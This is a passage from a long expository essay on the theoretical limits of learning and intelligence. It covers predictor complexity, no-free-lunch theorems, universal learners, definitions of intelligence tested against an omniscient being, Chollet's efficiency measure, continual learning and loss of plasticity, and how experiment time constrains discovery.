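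Legg also proved that a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of nearly n bits or more. Any predictor fails to learn its opposite sequence, which a program can generate by running the predictor and flipping its answers. The flipping takes only a short instruction, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor's complexity were much below n bits, its opposite sequence would therefore be one of those it was supposed to learn. A predictor with a complexity of 10,000 bits, for example, fails on some sequence with a complexity of not much over 10,000 bits, however long it runs and however much data it gets.

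A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a million coin tosses and continues with zeros. But Legg shows that there are sequences that only complex predictors can learn. The extra information in such a predictor has to be there from the start, because the predictor can't learn it by watching the sequence.

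Legg also found a limit on what mathematicians can prove about predictors. For any sound system of axioms, there is a level of complexity above which the system can't prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to that level. If it could do so for arbitrarily high levels, a short program could search for a proof that some predictor learns all sequences up to a billion bits of complexity, and then run that predictor. The short program would therefore be a predictor that learns all those sequences, but it would be far too simple to do that. Powerful predictors exist at every level, but above a certain point we couldn't prove that we had found one.

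### The no-free-lunch theorems

Ambainis notes in *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* that Gold's theory, unlike other theories of learning, makes no assumptions about probabilities in the world. The no-free-lunch theorems do make such an assumption, and some of their best-known versions were published in the 1990s by David Wolpert, who also proved the results about predictors inside the universe.

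*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates these theorems with someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and predicts whether it will be tasty. Each bowl is either tasty or not, so three days have eight possible histories. A prediction method has to choose between two answers in seven possible situations: one before the first bowl, two after the first, and four after the second. That makes 128 possible methods, and every method has the same record across the eight histories taken together.

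| Wrong predictions | Number of histories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |

If each history is equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average, whether it predicts that tomorrow will be like today or different from today. The theorems extend this result to much larger problems, such as classifying objects the learner hasn't seen. Under this kind of averaging, every method reaches the same ceiling on learning, including one that ignores the data.

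Wolpert originally took this to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Researchers often use cross-validation, in which they test several methods on data held back from training and choose the one that does best. The theorems imply that this is no better on average than choosing the one that does worst.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the assumption that all histories are equally likely. Under this assumption, after two tasty bowls, the third is exactly as likely to be tasty as not. The same holds after any other start, so each bowl is in effect a fair coin toss. The assumption therefore rules out learning in advance, and we shouldn't be surprised that no method learns. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) makes a similar objection about searching for the highest value of a function. If all functions are equally likely, nearly all the probability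 falls on functions that are close to random, because these far outnumber functions with some structure.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe exactly when all search methods do equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely functions. This happens if and only if rearranging the values of any function in the set always gives a function that is also in the set. Very few sets meet this condition, and Igel and Toussaint think the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form one that does.

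Wolpert replies in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that the theorems still matter if the situations aren't equally likely. How well an algorithm performs depends on how closely it matches the actual probabilities, and unequal probabilities alone don't favour any particular algorithm. This is correct, but it is weaker than the claim that all algorithms are equivalent. It means that a reason to prefer one algorithm has to come from some view about which situations are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald similarly argue that an algorithm that goes straight from data to conclusions must have some bias built in. Many standard algorithms instead require the user to supply a model, which makes the bias explicit, and they provably do well relative to that model.

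### Learning whenever learning is possible

Another approach is to accept that every learner fails at some tasks and look for a learner that fails only where no learner could succeed. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2021) studies tasks in which inputs arrive one after another and a fixed but unknown rule determines each input's label. For example, the inputs might be places on a map, and the labels might indicate whether the ground there is above 100 metres.

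A learner is universally consistent for a process that produces inputs if its average error tends to zero whatever rule labels the inputs. Some processes make this impossible. If each new input comes from a region that no earlier input came from, the earlier labels may carry no information about the next one. Hanneke calls a learner optimistically universal if it is universally consistent for every process for which some learner is. *Open Problem* (2021) explains the name by arguing that anyone who pursues a goal already assumes it is possible, so a strategy may as well rely on that assumption, but ideally on no others.

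Whether such a learner exists depends on what the learner gets to see.

| Setting | What the learner sees | Does an optimistically universal learner exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive | Labelled examples, and then nothing more | No, if the inputs form a continuum |
| Self-adaptive | Labelled examples, and then further inputs without labels | Yes |
| Online | The right label after every prediction | Yes |
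| Choosing actions, with a fixed reward rule | Only the reward for the action it chose | Yes, if there are finitely many actions |
| Choosing actions, with changing rewards | Only the reward for the action it chose | No, if the inputs form a continuum |

Hanneke proved the first two results. The same processes are learnable in both settings. For every learnable process, some learner succeeds even if it has to stop learning after the labelled examples. No single learner of this kind can succeed for all learnable processes, but one that continues to observe unlabelled inputs can. Hanneke also proved that no statistical test can reliably determine from the data whether a process is learnable, so learnability has to be assumed.

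Moïse Blanchard solved the online case, which had remained open, for errors of bounded size in *Universal Online Learning* (2022). His learner is a variation on the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new input the label of the most similar earlier one. The ordinary method is not optimistically universal. Blanchard's version deletes an earlier input after using it a fixed number of times, such as twice, which limits how many errors any one example can cause.

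In the settings with actions, the learner is like an online shop that recommends products. The shop learns whether a customer buys the product it recommended, but not whether they would have bought a different one. *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet, 2023) shows that no optimistically universal learner exists if the rewards can change over time. The proof relies on a conflict between learning about each customer separately and drawing general conclusions from all of them.

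Suppose one product is a safe choice and another is a gamble. Under some processes, trying the gamble too often loses too much, so a successful learner must try it less and less. Under others, the same customers return often enough to make it worth finding out which of them like the gamble. Different learners can succeed in each case, but one cautious enough for the first kind of process misses these rewards in the second. Blanchard and colleagues describe this as the first such failure in online learning. In the ordinary online setting, where the learner sees every correct label, a universal learner exists even if an adversary chooses the labels, provided we compare it with the best fixed rule.

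Knowing something about the rule in advance can make a universal learner harder to find. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label indicates whether the number is above a secret threshold. If a learner knows which million numbers will come up, the threshold can divide them in only a million and one ways. A learner that always predicts the label given by most of the remaining possibilities makes at most 19 mistakes. So for every process, there is a learner designed for it that can learn it.

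Now suppose the learner doesn't know the process, and each number is the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold. The earlier labels don't reveal which half the threshold is in, so whatever the learner does, there are thresholds for which it is wrong at least half the time.

*A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) generalises this example. Even when every process is learnable for a given class of rules, one learner can succeed on all of them only if the class has no infinite Littlestone tree. This is an endlessly branching series of questions in which every finite run of answers fits some rule in the class. For more than two labels, *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) uses a more complicated kind of tree to determine when every process is learnable. Restricting the rules makes more processes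 learnable, so a universal learner has to succeed on more of them.

### What a best learner requires

For the prediction of sequences, the existence of a best learner depends on how the learner compares with the sequences that count.

| Learner | Sequences that count | Is there a best learner? |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | All computable sequences | No |
| Computable | Those that programs can generate within a given computable time limit | Yes |
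| Computable | Those with a complexity of at most n bits | Yes |
| Not necessarily computable | All computable sequences | Yes |
| Not necessarily computable | All sequences | No |

A predictor can learn every sequence in a set only if its opposite sequence is outside the set. A predictor that learns every sequence that can be generated within a time limit is slow, so its opposite sequence takes too long to generate to be in the set. For Legg's predictors, the opposite sequence is outside the set because the predictors are complex, and for Solomonoff's, because the predictor is incomputable. Where the answer in the table is no, the opposite sequence is always in the set, and another learner of the same kind can learn it.

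Even if no learner can succeed at everything, there may still be a best one, which succeeds wherever any other learner does. Hanneke's self-adaptive setting has such a learner. But one learner cannot always combine the successes of the others. Blum and Blum describe two families for which this is impossible, even though each family has a learner that succeeds on all of it.

We can avoid these difficulties by giving every task a probability and comparing average scores. A learner that starts with exactly these probabilities and updates them correctly then has the lowest expected error, though it may not be computable. But which learner is best depends largely on the probabilities we choose. If all histories are equally probable, for example, all learners have the same expected error.

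Most of these results also concern only the long run and place no limit on the learner's memory. A predictor that learns every computable sequence would still learn them all if we reversed its first million guesses, though it might learn much less efficiently.

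## Whether a being with nothing left to learn is intelligent

Omniscience is an obvious ceiling on knowledge, but whether it is also a ceiling on intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined. A being that already knew every truth, if one could exist, would not need evidence, as even the best possible learner does. Nobody could teach it anything, and nothing could surprise it. Nothing could be more intelligent than this being if intelligence means getting things right, but if intelligence means learning, the being might have none at all, or the word might not apply to it.

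In 1971 the psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished crystallised intelligence, the skills and knowledge a person already has, from fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems. Chollet finds a similar split in AI research. In 1968 Marvin Minsky described AI as the science of making machines do what would require intelligence if people did it. John McCarthy, according to a later paraphrase, thought the machines should do tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for. An omniscient being would have all possible crystallised intelligence, but it would never meet the kind of task McCarthy described, so it would have no occasion to use fluid intelligence.

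### Success, adaptation and efficiency

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 definitions of intelligence into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An omniscient being that could act would do very well by this standard, because it would always know which action served its goals best.

An omniscient being would even outperform every agent the theory allows. In formal versions of this definition, an agent is a rule that turns what it has observed so far into an action. Suppose a corridor ends in two doors, with a prize behind the left door in one environment and behind the right door in another, and nothing in the corridor shows which environment it is. A fixed rule opens the same door both times, so it wins only one prize. A being that knew where the prize was would win both, but it would not count as an agent in the theory, because its choice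 would depend on something it had not observed.

The computer scientist Pei Wang has argued since the 1990s that intelligence is the capacity to adapt to the environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system's resources are insufficient if its memory and speed are limited and tasks can arrive at any time, with deadlines. Its knowledge is insufficient if a new task or observation can fall outside what it knows or contradict its beliefs. A chess program with unlimited time to search every line of play to the end would play perfectly without showing any intelligence in this sense.

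An omniscient being would never be short of knowledge, so it would never be in the situation that Wang's definition describes. It could still rank highly, because it might have a capacity to adapt that it never needs, just as someone who has never been in the dark may have excellent night vision. It might also be short of time. If it took a week to recall any one fact, it would have to manage its memory well, and some omniscient beings could be better at that than others.

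Chollet's definition is the least favourable to the omniscient being. He argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can produce any level of skill. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For each task, his 2019 formula multiplies the skill a system reaches by the difficulty of generalisation, then divides by the sum of the system's priors and experience. It then averages the results over different courses of training and over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on tasks we value more.

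- Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with. For people, they include an inborn sense that the world contains separate objects.
- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives in training and did not already have.
- The difficulty of generalisation is the share of the solution that goes beyond both the training examples and what the system contained at the start. If a test only repeats the training examples, the difficulty is close to zero.

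Suppose two students take the same hundred Italian lessons and do equally well in the exam. One already spoke Spanish, and the other spoke only Finnish. Chollet's formula gives the Finnish speaker the higher score, since the Spanish speaker began with much of the grammar and vocabulary. pgpbpadilla, a blogger who works through the formula, likewise concludes that when two systems both perform a task optimally, the one with less prior knowledge counts as more intelligent.

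An omniscient being would start with the complete solution to every task. It would have nothing to generalise, so its score would be zero. A stone would also score zero, because no training would give it any skill. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. An omniscient being would have no roads left to build, however good it was at building them.

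The being's score of zero depends on when we start measuring. If it became omniscient by learning, it could score very highly for the years in which it learned everything and zero from then on, without having lost any ability. Chollet's formula therefore measures how well a system learned over a particular period. It is sensible for comparing students who take the same course, but it seems strange to conclude that the best student had no intelligence after finishing.

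The formula also depends on the choice of programming language because it uses ratios of Kolmogorov complexities, as Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence*. Changing the language changes each complexity by at most a fixed amount, but it can change a ratio greatly. Suppose the shortest solution to a task takes 100 bits, of which only 1 bit goes beyond the training examples. The difficulty is then 1/100. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, it is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. Even the omniscient being would no longer score zero in such a language. Gurevich accepts that one could in principle choose a language with as little built-in information as possible. Even then, no program can estimate all these complexities to within a fixed margin of error.

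Gurevich thinks Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on the formula. He likes the idea behind it but doubts that it captures everything people mean by intelligence. When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about it, Valiant replied that any such model has to describe an identifiable phenomenon in the real world. Chollet's formula describes something real about students and training programs, but it wasn't made for a being with nothing to learn.

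### Having answers and finding them

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold a sensible conversation without thinking. Its programmers set a time limit for the conversation, say an hour. They write a sensible reply to every opening message a judge could type, then to everything the judge could type next, and so on until the hour is over. The machine stores all these conversations. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

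Nobody could build this machine, because a single message of 100 letters and spaces can take more than 10^143 forms, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block needed it only to be possible in principle, since he was arguing against the view that intelligence is just a capacity to respond sensibly. The machine has that capacity, but Block judged it no more intelligent than a toaster and credited the intelligence behind its answers to its programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

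Chollet makes a similar point about chess programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so when a person plays well, we can infer that they are good at learning. A program's skill doesn't support this inference, because the skill may have come from its developers. He thinks people who credit the program with intelligence are confusing a skill with the process of developing it.

Any measure based only on behaviour must give Block's machine the same score as a person who would say the same things. This is a serious objection to defining intelligence as success at goals, but it hardly matters when we judge real machines. Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that a long enough conversation can rule out a stored table, because no table that would fit in the universe could hold all the replies. A machine that passes such a test must be working out at least some of its answers.

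The usual way to expose memorised answers is to ask something new. *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet's textbook, gives the example of a student who has memorised the last three years of exam questions without understanding the subject. A new problem will expose this student, but it won't expose Block's machine during the hour-long test, because the machine's table covers everything the judge could ask. The method won't work on an omniscient being either, because no problem is new to it.

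Despite this likeness, an omniscient being would understand its answers, whereas Block's machine only matches strings of letters, and nothing in it represents what they mean. The being would know that 7,406 divided by 23 is 322, and it would also know why, because facts about which truths explain or follow from others are themselves truths. Thomas Aquinas held that God does not reason from one thing to another but sees effects in their causes, and he considered having to reason in steps a limitation of human minds. If he is right, an intellect works things out when it cannot see the answer directly, and a being that never worked anything out could still have the greatest possible understanding.

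Knowing every truth about proofs may not be enough to prove anything. Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something differs from knowing truths about it, since someone might know all the facts about swimming and still be unable to swim. Some later philosophers reject the distinction. If Ryle was right, the definition of omniscience doesn't settle whether the being could have found its answers for itself.

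### A capacity to learn that is never used

We could test for this ability by removing some of the being's knowledge. If we erased one entry in Block's table, the machine would have no reply at that point and no way to produce one. If we erased the answer to 7,406 ÷ 23 from an omniscient being's memory, it might be able to work it out. A being that could do this would have the capacity to learn even when it had nothing left to learn, just as a good swimmer standing on the beach still has the ability to swim.

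The result depends on how much we erase. If the being still knew that 23 × 322 = 7,406, it could recover the quotient in one step. If we also erased that fact and everything else that would reveal the answer, it would have to do the division. If we erased all of its arithmetic, it would have to rediscover the subject. Erasing more gives us a better test of its ability to learn, but leaves a being less like the one we started with. Classical theists who think God is omniscient by nature would say that the test can't apply to God, because God could not lack any knowledge.

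Of two omniscient beings for which the test does make sense, one might quickly relearn anything it lost, while the other could relearn nothing. As long as both remain omniscient, they give the same answers and know the same truths, except perhaps those that each can express only by saying "I". If the capacity to learn counts as intelligence, the first is more intelligent. Omniscience would then not be a maximum of intelligence, even though nobody could improve on either being's answers.

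It seems reasonable to call the first being more intelligent, since we make similar judgments about people who know the same amount but would cope differently with something unfamiliar. But we usually care about this difference because people do run into unfamiliar things. For a being that never could, the extra ability would not change anything it did.

### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

In his post comparing raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, apparently from spring 2026, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". A system converts experience into general models it can apply to new situations, and there is a limit to how much it can get from a given amount of experience. Chollet says people already come close to this limit, and can get most of machines' advantages in speed, working memory and recall from external tools.

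Towell, whose reply appeared on 10 April, takes the limit to be Solomonoff's predictor, whose total error has a bound that depends on the complexity of what it predicts. This supports the idea that efficiency has an optimum, but it doesn't show that people are near it. As evidence for Chollet's view, Towell says that people score about 85 per cent on ARC, the set of abstract puzzles Chollet published in 2019, and that AI systems score much lower. But OpenAI's o3 model had already reached 87.5 per cent on the original puzzles in December 2024, using a great deal of computation. Neither score shows how close anyone is to the optimum, because the percentage of puzzles solved leaves out how much experience went into solving them.

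Towell accepts that the ratio has an optimum and that people do well by that measure, but denies that this makes human intelligence nearly optimal in general. He argues, among other things, that no method is best for every distribution of problems, by the no-free-lunch theorem. Evolution fitted human minds to the problems of our ancestors, such as keeping track of a small group of people, and those minds may be badly suited to other problems.

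Chollet himself once used the same theorem to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) objected that the theorem has little bearing on the real world, where the future does resemble the past. It also quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought that citing the theorem to establish limits on AI was "not a promising sign". The reply's objection also weakens Towell's argument, since we can't use the theorem to identify which real problems people handle badly.

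Towell argues more specifically that people can hold only about seven things in working memory at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner must still think about them a few at a time and may miss a pattern that involves all of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Thousands of parts in a protein affect one another, and people had worked on predicting protein shapes for decades with the help of supercomputers.

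Working through the variables a few at a time is less of a limitation than Towell suggests. Suppose a lamp is lit whenever an odd number of 500 switches are on, and each switch is set at random. We can't tell whether the lamp is lit by looking at any seven of the switches, or even 499 of them. But someone can work it out by going along the row and remembering only whether the number of switches on so far is odd or even. Turing modelled his machines on a person with pencil and paper who attends to a few symbols at a time, and such a person can in principle carry out any computation. In practice, the calculations AlphaFold does for one protein would take a person far longer than a lifetime.

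AlphaFold also learned from well over 100,000 known protein structures. Its success shows that a system can greatly outperform people simply by processing more and larger examples. It doesn't show that AlphaFold makes better use of each example than a biologist would, which is what Chollet's ratio measures.

Towell also suggests that people's hunches show how much experience they fail to convert. An experienced mechanic may sense that an engine is about to fail without knowing why. But if the mechanic replaces the part in time, the experience has produced a useful skill, which Chollet's formula counts whether or not anyone can explain it.

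Towell objects more broadly that intelligence has many dimensions besides the efficient use of examples, including speed, breadth and the number of things a mind can relate at once. Improving one may worsen another, so there may be no best combination overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities in some areas and subhuman ones in others. A mind could then be close to an optimum on one dimension and still have much room to improve on another.

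### A game with a best possible score

A guessing game shows what is right about Chollet's claim. One player picks a number from 1 to 1,024, with every number equally likely, and the other finds it by asking yes-or-no questions. The best method is to halve the remaining numbers each time, for example by first asking whether the number is above 512. Since 1,024 is 2 to the power 10, this always takes ten questions.

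No other strategy for finding one of 1,024 numbers with yes-or-no questions averages fewer than ten questions. Ten answers can come in 1,024 combinations, exactly one for each number. If a strategy identifies one number after only nine questions, that number takes up two combinations, because the tenth answer could be either yes or no. That leaves 1,022 combinations for the other 1,023 numbers, so two numbers have to share a combination and need an eleventh question to separate them. The total for all 1,024 numbers then rises from 10,240 questions to 10,241. Any strategy that saves questions on some numbers adds at least as many on others.

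| How the player asks | Average number of questions | Efficiency compared with the best player |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the numbers one by one | about 512 | 2% |
| Halves the numbers, but asks each question twice | 20 | 50% |
| Halves them, but wastes two questions per game | 12 | 83% |
| Always halves them | 10 | 100% |

A player who tries the numbers one by one can save about 500 questions per game by learning to halve the remaining range with each question. A player who averages 12 questions can save only 2, however intelligent they become, because the best possible average is 10. Chollet is clearly right that a ratio of this kind has a maximum and that improvements near it are small, at least when measured in questions.

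An omniscient player would need no questions. This doesn't break the limit of ten questions, because that limit applies to players who start out knowing only that every number is equally likely. In this game, knowing the answer therefore gives a player an advantage that no improvement in learning, such as asking better questions, could match.

The optimum also depends on the probabilities. Suppose the other player picks 7 half the time and otherwise picks one of the remaining 1,023 numbers at random. The best player first asks whether the number is 7, which ends the game half the time. Otherwise the player needs about ten more questions, so the average is about six. Someone who keeps halving the numbers as before will still need ten. A player may therefore look perfect under one set of probabilities and have plenty to gain under another, which is the sound part of Towell's no-free-lunch argument.

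### Larger and more varied problems

Chollet's conclusion that there is little room above human intelligence doesn't follow from the existence of an optimum for each problem. Suppose two players both average ten questions in the game with 1,024 numbers. One keeps a list of the numbers that are still possible and crosses off half of them after each question. The other writes numbers in binary and asks about one digit at a time. In a game with 2^300 numbers, the first player can't start, because the list would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The second finishes in 300 questions. Both were as efficient as possible in the small game, but the second can play much larger games.

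The number of questions also doesn't measure the thinking needed to choose them. Halving a range of numbers is easy, but a mechanic looking for one of 1,024 faults in an engine must know which tests would rule out half of them. Only certain tests may be available, and Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the best order for them is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. Two mechanics might therefore need the same number of tests, though one spends a minute planning them and the other a year. A third might be just as good with engines but unable to diagnose a patient, because the possible causes and available tests are different.

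Small improvements in reliability at each step can also matter a lot in a long task. If a project has 100 steps that must all succeed, someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes the project about 37 per cent of the time. With 99.9 per cent reliability at each step, that becomes about 90 per cent. The chance of completing the project more than doubles, even though the person was already within one percentage point of the ceiling at each step.

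Chollet could reply that the size of a problem, the speed of the work and the range of subjects are matters of memory, computing power and knowledge, and that his claim was only about intelligence. That use of the word is consistent, but it means a being could be no more intelligent than a person and still solve problems that nobody else could begin. It could also reach the optimum in the game with 1,024 numbers and then go on to study engines, diseases and proteins, with more to learn in each.

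## Whether learning can continue for ever

An agent that has mastered one subject can move on to another, but its memory may fill up before it runs out of subjects. Endless learning is therefore different from endless accumulation. An agent learns endlessly if there is never a last thing that it learns, and it accumulates endlessly if the amount it knows at any one time grows without limit. An agent that forgets could learn endlessly without accumulating endlessly.

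An agent with n bits of memory has at most 2^n possible states, or 1,048,576 if n is 20. If the agent follows fixed rules and receives nothing from outside, each state determines the next. Within 2^n steps it must therefore return to an earlier state, and after that it repeats the same sequence of states for ever. An isolated mind with a fixed memory can have only finitely many different thoughts.

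Input from outside can break the loop. Suppose a device records the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar each day, writing over the previous day's rate. After ten years it has learned about 3,650 rates but retains only the latest. It can continue learning for as long as the rate keeps changing.

By Putnam's argument, there is also no best learner among agents with the same amount of memory, since reversing a predictor's guesses takes no extra memory.

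### Worlds larger than the agent

In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, that in many problems the agent is far smaller than its world and can't store the best action for every situation. They argued that this will remain true even if computing power keeps growing exponentially. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, write that a small agent in a big world has to take in and keep the right information and discard the rest.

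Suppose a traveller visits 1,000 towns in a fixed order, spends 100 days in each, and then starts again. The morning bus is always late in half of the towns and always on time in the rest. Each day the traveller guesses which it will be. A traveller who always makes the same guess is right half the time. One who remembers only whether the last bus was late and guesses the same again needs one bit of memory, is wrong at most once in each town, and so is right at least 99 per cent of the time. But the traveller with one bit has to relearn the same facts on every tour, although the towns never change. With about 1,017 bits, enough for a note on each town and a count of the days, the traveller could learn everything on the first tour and then stop learning.

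*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) makes this idea exact for agents that learn from rewards. It describes an agent as searching through a set of basic behaviours. As *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) summarises it, an agent stops learning if it eventually adopts one of these behaviours permanently. A problem belongs to continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning. If the set contains only "always guess late" and "always guess on time", the traveller with one bit keeps switching between them for ever.

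Whether an agent counts as learning under this definition depends on which behaviours we put in the stock. If we add "guess whatever the last bus did", the same traveller follows a single behaviour from the second day and no longer counts as learning. The choice of agents to compare also matters, since a traveller with 1,017 bits does better than one with a single bit even though it eventually stops learning.

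Building a larger agent can't end the need to keep learning if the agent is part of the world it learns about. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) considers such agents. An example of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation. An agent would be a finite patch of cells, and the rest of the grid would always be larger.

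Lewandowski and colleagues measure such an agent by its "interactivity", which uses Kolmogorov complexity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour).

The second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour given the past as input. An agent that alternates between two actions has an interactivity close to zero, because its future is simple. One that acts on coin tosses also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity. A larger agent has a higher ceiling, and an infinite grid always has room for a larger agent.

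Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, and call this claim speculative. A music box that repeats a long random tune seems to be a counterexample. The tune is complex but predictable to anyone who has heard it once, so the music box scores highly without learning anything. For practical use, they replace the formula for interactivity with a quantity that an agent can estimate, namely how much worse it would predict its own behaviour if it stopped learning now. They prove that an agent pursuing this quantity does worse if it stops learning. But an agent that stops scores zero by definition, so the theorem is little evidence that an agent with a different goal, such as predicting whether buses will be late, would also do worse.

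### Networks that lose the ability to learn

An agent can lose the ability to learn even when it has good reason to continue. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that this happens to ordinary neural networks, an effect known as loss of plasticity. In one experiment, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs, then two other kinds, and so on through 2,000 pairs. It got 89 per cent of the pictures right on an early pair but only 77 per cent on the last, about as many as a simple linear model. Unlike ordinary forgetting, loss of plasticity made the network worse at learning new tasks. Some of its units had come to give the same output whatever input they received.

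Dohare and colleagues also found a remedy, continual backpropagation, which regularly picks a few units that contribute little and gives them new random connections. Networks trained this way kept learning through thousands of tasks.

Other work has changed the network's units. In Lewandowski and colleagues' 2025 experiment, an agent saw only its own actions and had to act in ways that it could predict only by continuing to learn. Networks with ReLU units, a common kind that turns negative numbers into zero, soon failed and produced actions without predictable structure. Deep linear networks, which lack these units, sustained this behaviour and produced slowly changing waves. Adding layers improved their scores a lot, and widening the layers improved them slightly. But a linear network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, however many layers it has, so it can't represent most of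 what ordinary networks learn. Another proposal, deep Fourier features, uses sine and cosine units to keep some of the stability of linear networks without this restriction.

Loss of plasticity therefore looks like a fault in particular networks and training methods rather than a general limit on learning. However, no experiment with a few thousand tasks can show that a remedy works for ever.

### What an agent can gain without new data

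A program that receives no data can run for a very long time, but its algorithmic information, meaning the Kolmogorov complexity of its contents, hardly increases. Suppose a program p runs by itself for t steps. To reproduce everything then in its memory, we need only p, the number t and a short instruction to run p for t steps. Writing t in binary takes about log₂ t bits, so

K(memory after t steps) ≤ K(p) + log₂ t + a few more bits.

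| Steps | Bits needed to write the number of steps |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 10^9 | 30 |
| 10^18 | 60 |
| 10^80 | 266 |

Marking where the number ends takes about 16 more bits in the last row. Even 10^80 steps therefore add fewer than 300 bits, apart from a fixed number of bits for the instruction. A trillion digits of π fill a great deal of memory, but a short program could regenerate them.

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney used this limit to argue that a program could not become vastly more intelligent by rewriting itself in isolation. If intelligence depends on algorithmic information, a program that rewrites itself a billion times without new data gains only about 30 bits of that information. Mahoney concluded that a self-improving program has to get its knowledge from outside.

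Chess shows why intelligence should not be equated with algorithmic information. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. The trained network consisted of millions of numbers, but it contained hardly more algorithmic information than the training program and the rules, provided that its random choices came from a short seed. The rules already determine which moves are best, but AlphaZero needed an enormous amount of computation to learn to find good moves quickly. The physicist Charles Bennett calls an object "logically deep" if every reasonably short program for it takes a long time to run, and skill at chess seems to be deep in this sense.

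Mahoney's limit does apply to the range of sequences a predictor can learn. Legg proved that only a complex predictor can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. If a predictor starts with 10,000 bits and rewrites itself without outside input for 10^80 steps, it ends with at most about 10,300 bits, ignoring the constant. It still can't learn every sequence up to a much higher complexity, though it may have become far faster at learning the sequences within its range.

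An agent can't compute facts that don't follow from what it already knows. For example, it can't work out who won the 1972 world chess championship from the rules of chess. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that Archimedes, though a brilliant mathematician, did not discover relativity or prove Fermat's Last Theorem because he lacked knowledge that people accumulated only later. Relativity is a theory about the physical world, and Archimedes had no measurements that could have led him to it. But Fermat's Last Theorem follows from axioms about numbers, so in principle he could have proved it without any measurements. Luuk accepts that mathematics is an exception, though finding a proof still takes time.

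### The time that experiments take

Learning needs new data, and the experiments that produce them can be slow. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. Luuk, who works for the drug company Pfizer, notes that a new drug may need weeks of synthesis, months of toxicity tests and years of clinical trials, however good the idea behind it.

Luuk models how this delay affects agents that differ only in how well they choose experiments. In two of the scenarios, an agent faces 100 hypotheses that might be useful and 900 that never are. It starts with 10 of the 100 confirmed and can test some of the others only after confirming those they depend on. A test takes 1 unit of time in the "digital" scenario and 100 in the "physical" one. With a certain probability, the agent picks the available hypothesis that would bring the largest immediate gain; otherwise it picks one at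 random. The table gives the average time the agent takes to make all the gains available to it.

| How often the agent picks the best test | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| 90% of the time | 10.5 | 979 |
| Always | 9.4 | 902 |

The last agent, which Luuk calls an oracle, wastes almost no tests, but it still needs about nine, and each takes 100 units of time in the physical scenario. If reaching the end requires a minimum number of successive confirmations, no agent can finish in less than that number multiplied by the time per test. The oracle takes only about a tenth less time than the second agent.

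The oracle always takes the largest immediate gain, so an agent that looked further ahead might finish in fewer tests. Luuk replies that no plan can use fewer tests than the minimum required. This is true, but the simulation doesn't show that the oracle uses the minimum.

The model also assumes that agents run one test at a time, that each test gives a yes-or-no result about one hypothesis, and that no agent can make the tests faster. Luuk argues that running tests in parallel doesn't help when each depends on the result of the last, and that a new method of measurement needs testing too. This is reasonable, but Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could make all later tests much faster, which the model leaves out. For example, an international project took 13 years to sequence the first human genome, and a laboratory can now sequence one in less than a day. An intelligent agent might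 use its first few slow experiments to find ways to speed up the rest.

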